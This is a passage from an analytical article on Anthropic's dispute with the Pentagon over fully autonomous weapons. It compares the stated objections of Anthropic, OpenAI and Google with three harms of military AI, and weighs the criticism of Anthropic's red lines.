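Anthropic had already run into trouble for asking about the military's use of Claude. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as Maduro's capture. Michael cited the episode as a reason to fear that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection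 to how it had used Claude.

None of this broke Anthropic's two rules, because Maven only supports human decisions. That matters in law, but a human decision can be cursory. People reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each name Lavender produced.

### Why the companies object

In his February statement, Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because AI models are not yet reliable enough. If models improved and the Pentagon built the guardrails he wanted, Anthropic could supply its models for such weapons without contradicting the statement. Campaigners for a ban, such as the Future of Life Institute, would still object, because they think a machine should never decide to kill, however accurate it is.

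His second reason was that, without proper oversight, the weapons cannot exercise the judgement of trained troops. This is close to the argument about accountability, but it concerns the quality of decisions rather than who should be held responsible for them.

Amodei gave a third reason in a January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which warns that a huge swarm of AI-controlled drones could let a few people defeat any army or suppress dissent at home. The essay calls for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". This fear of concentrated power is the most catastrophic of his reasons. He did not repeat it in the weapons section of the February statement, where he was addressing a government that might have taken it as an accusation. Nor did he argue there that an armed AI might turn on its makers.

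Amodei's February statement begins with his belief in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat autocratic opponents. Khlaaf and West complained that AI companies use existential language to justify arming the state, and this sentence is better evidence for that than most of their own examples. But Amodei was referring to a threat from autocracies, not from AI, and he went on to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

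OpenAI and Google explained their positions less fully. OpenAI relied mostly on existing law and the limits of cloud deployment, and did not say why it would be wrong for a model to direct a weapon. Google said it remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The table compares these reasons with the three harms.

| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
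|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability gap | Partly, through its demand for oversight | Only where other rules require a human decision | Partly, in wording that does not bind the Pentagon |
| Targeting bias | Only as one kind of unreliability | Only through the Pentagon's own testing rules | Not mentioned in its statement on weapons |
| Lowered threshold for using force | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

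Anthropic acknowledged in court that models can reproduce skewed judgements from their training data, but it did not use this to argue about who would die by mistake. The third harm is understandably missing. All three companies want to help the American military act faster and at lower cost, and a company selling that service is unlikely to warn that it makes governments more willing to attack.

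### Attention or cover?

The best evidence that fear of catastrophe helped is that Anthropic held its position at the expense of its business with the Pentagon. It had an agreement worth up to $200 million and was negotiating for more work. Anthropic told the court that dropping its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its founders were worried about where advanced AI might lead. Its refusal made autonomous weapons front-page news, and pollsters began asking about them again. OpenAI then published its own position, which it might not have done otherwise. In this case, concern about catastrophe reinforced concern about autonomous weapons, though Anthropic may have gained as well as lost from the dispute, since some of ChatGPT's customers were looking for another chatbot.

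Critics have a strong argument that the red line blocked very little. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that large language models are too big and slow to run inside a drone. Amodei assured the Pentagon that, as far as he knew, his two exceptions had not delayed its use of Claude. So the rule excluded a use that was not yet practical, while still letting armies use the model to help find targets, which they already wanted to do. Yet the same researcher thought the terms mattered because companies would find it hard to tighten them once the models could do more. On that view, Anthropic was right to object early, and its rivals gave away something valuable.

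The government's supporters make a different objection. The AFPI, a think tank close to Trump, argued that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because the people who decide how to fight should answer to voters. Anthropic agrees that companies should not make military decisions, and says it only chose what to sell. Neither position addresses the problem that American law does not clearly forbid fully autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could include them.

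The dispute drew far more attention to fully autonomous weapons than it took away, while AI-assisted targeting continued much as before. This is partly because the public refusal concerned the weapons, not the targeting software. Google's contract mentions target selection, but few people have had reason to notice. Some of Google's own staff had not heard about the letter against the deal when Nolan spoke to the DeepMind researcher a week later.
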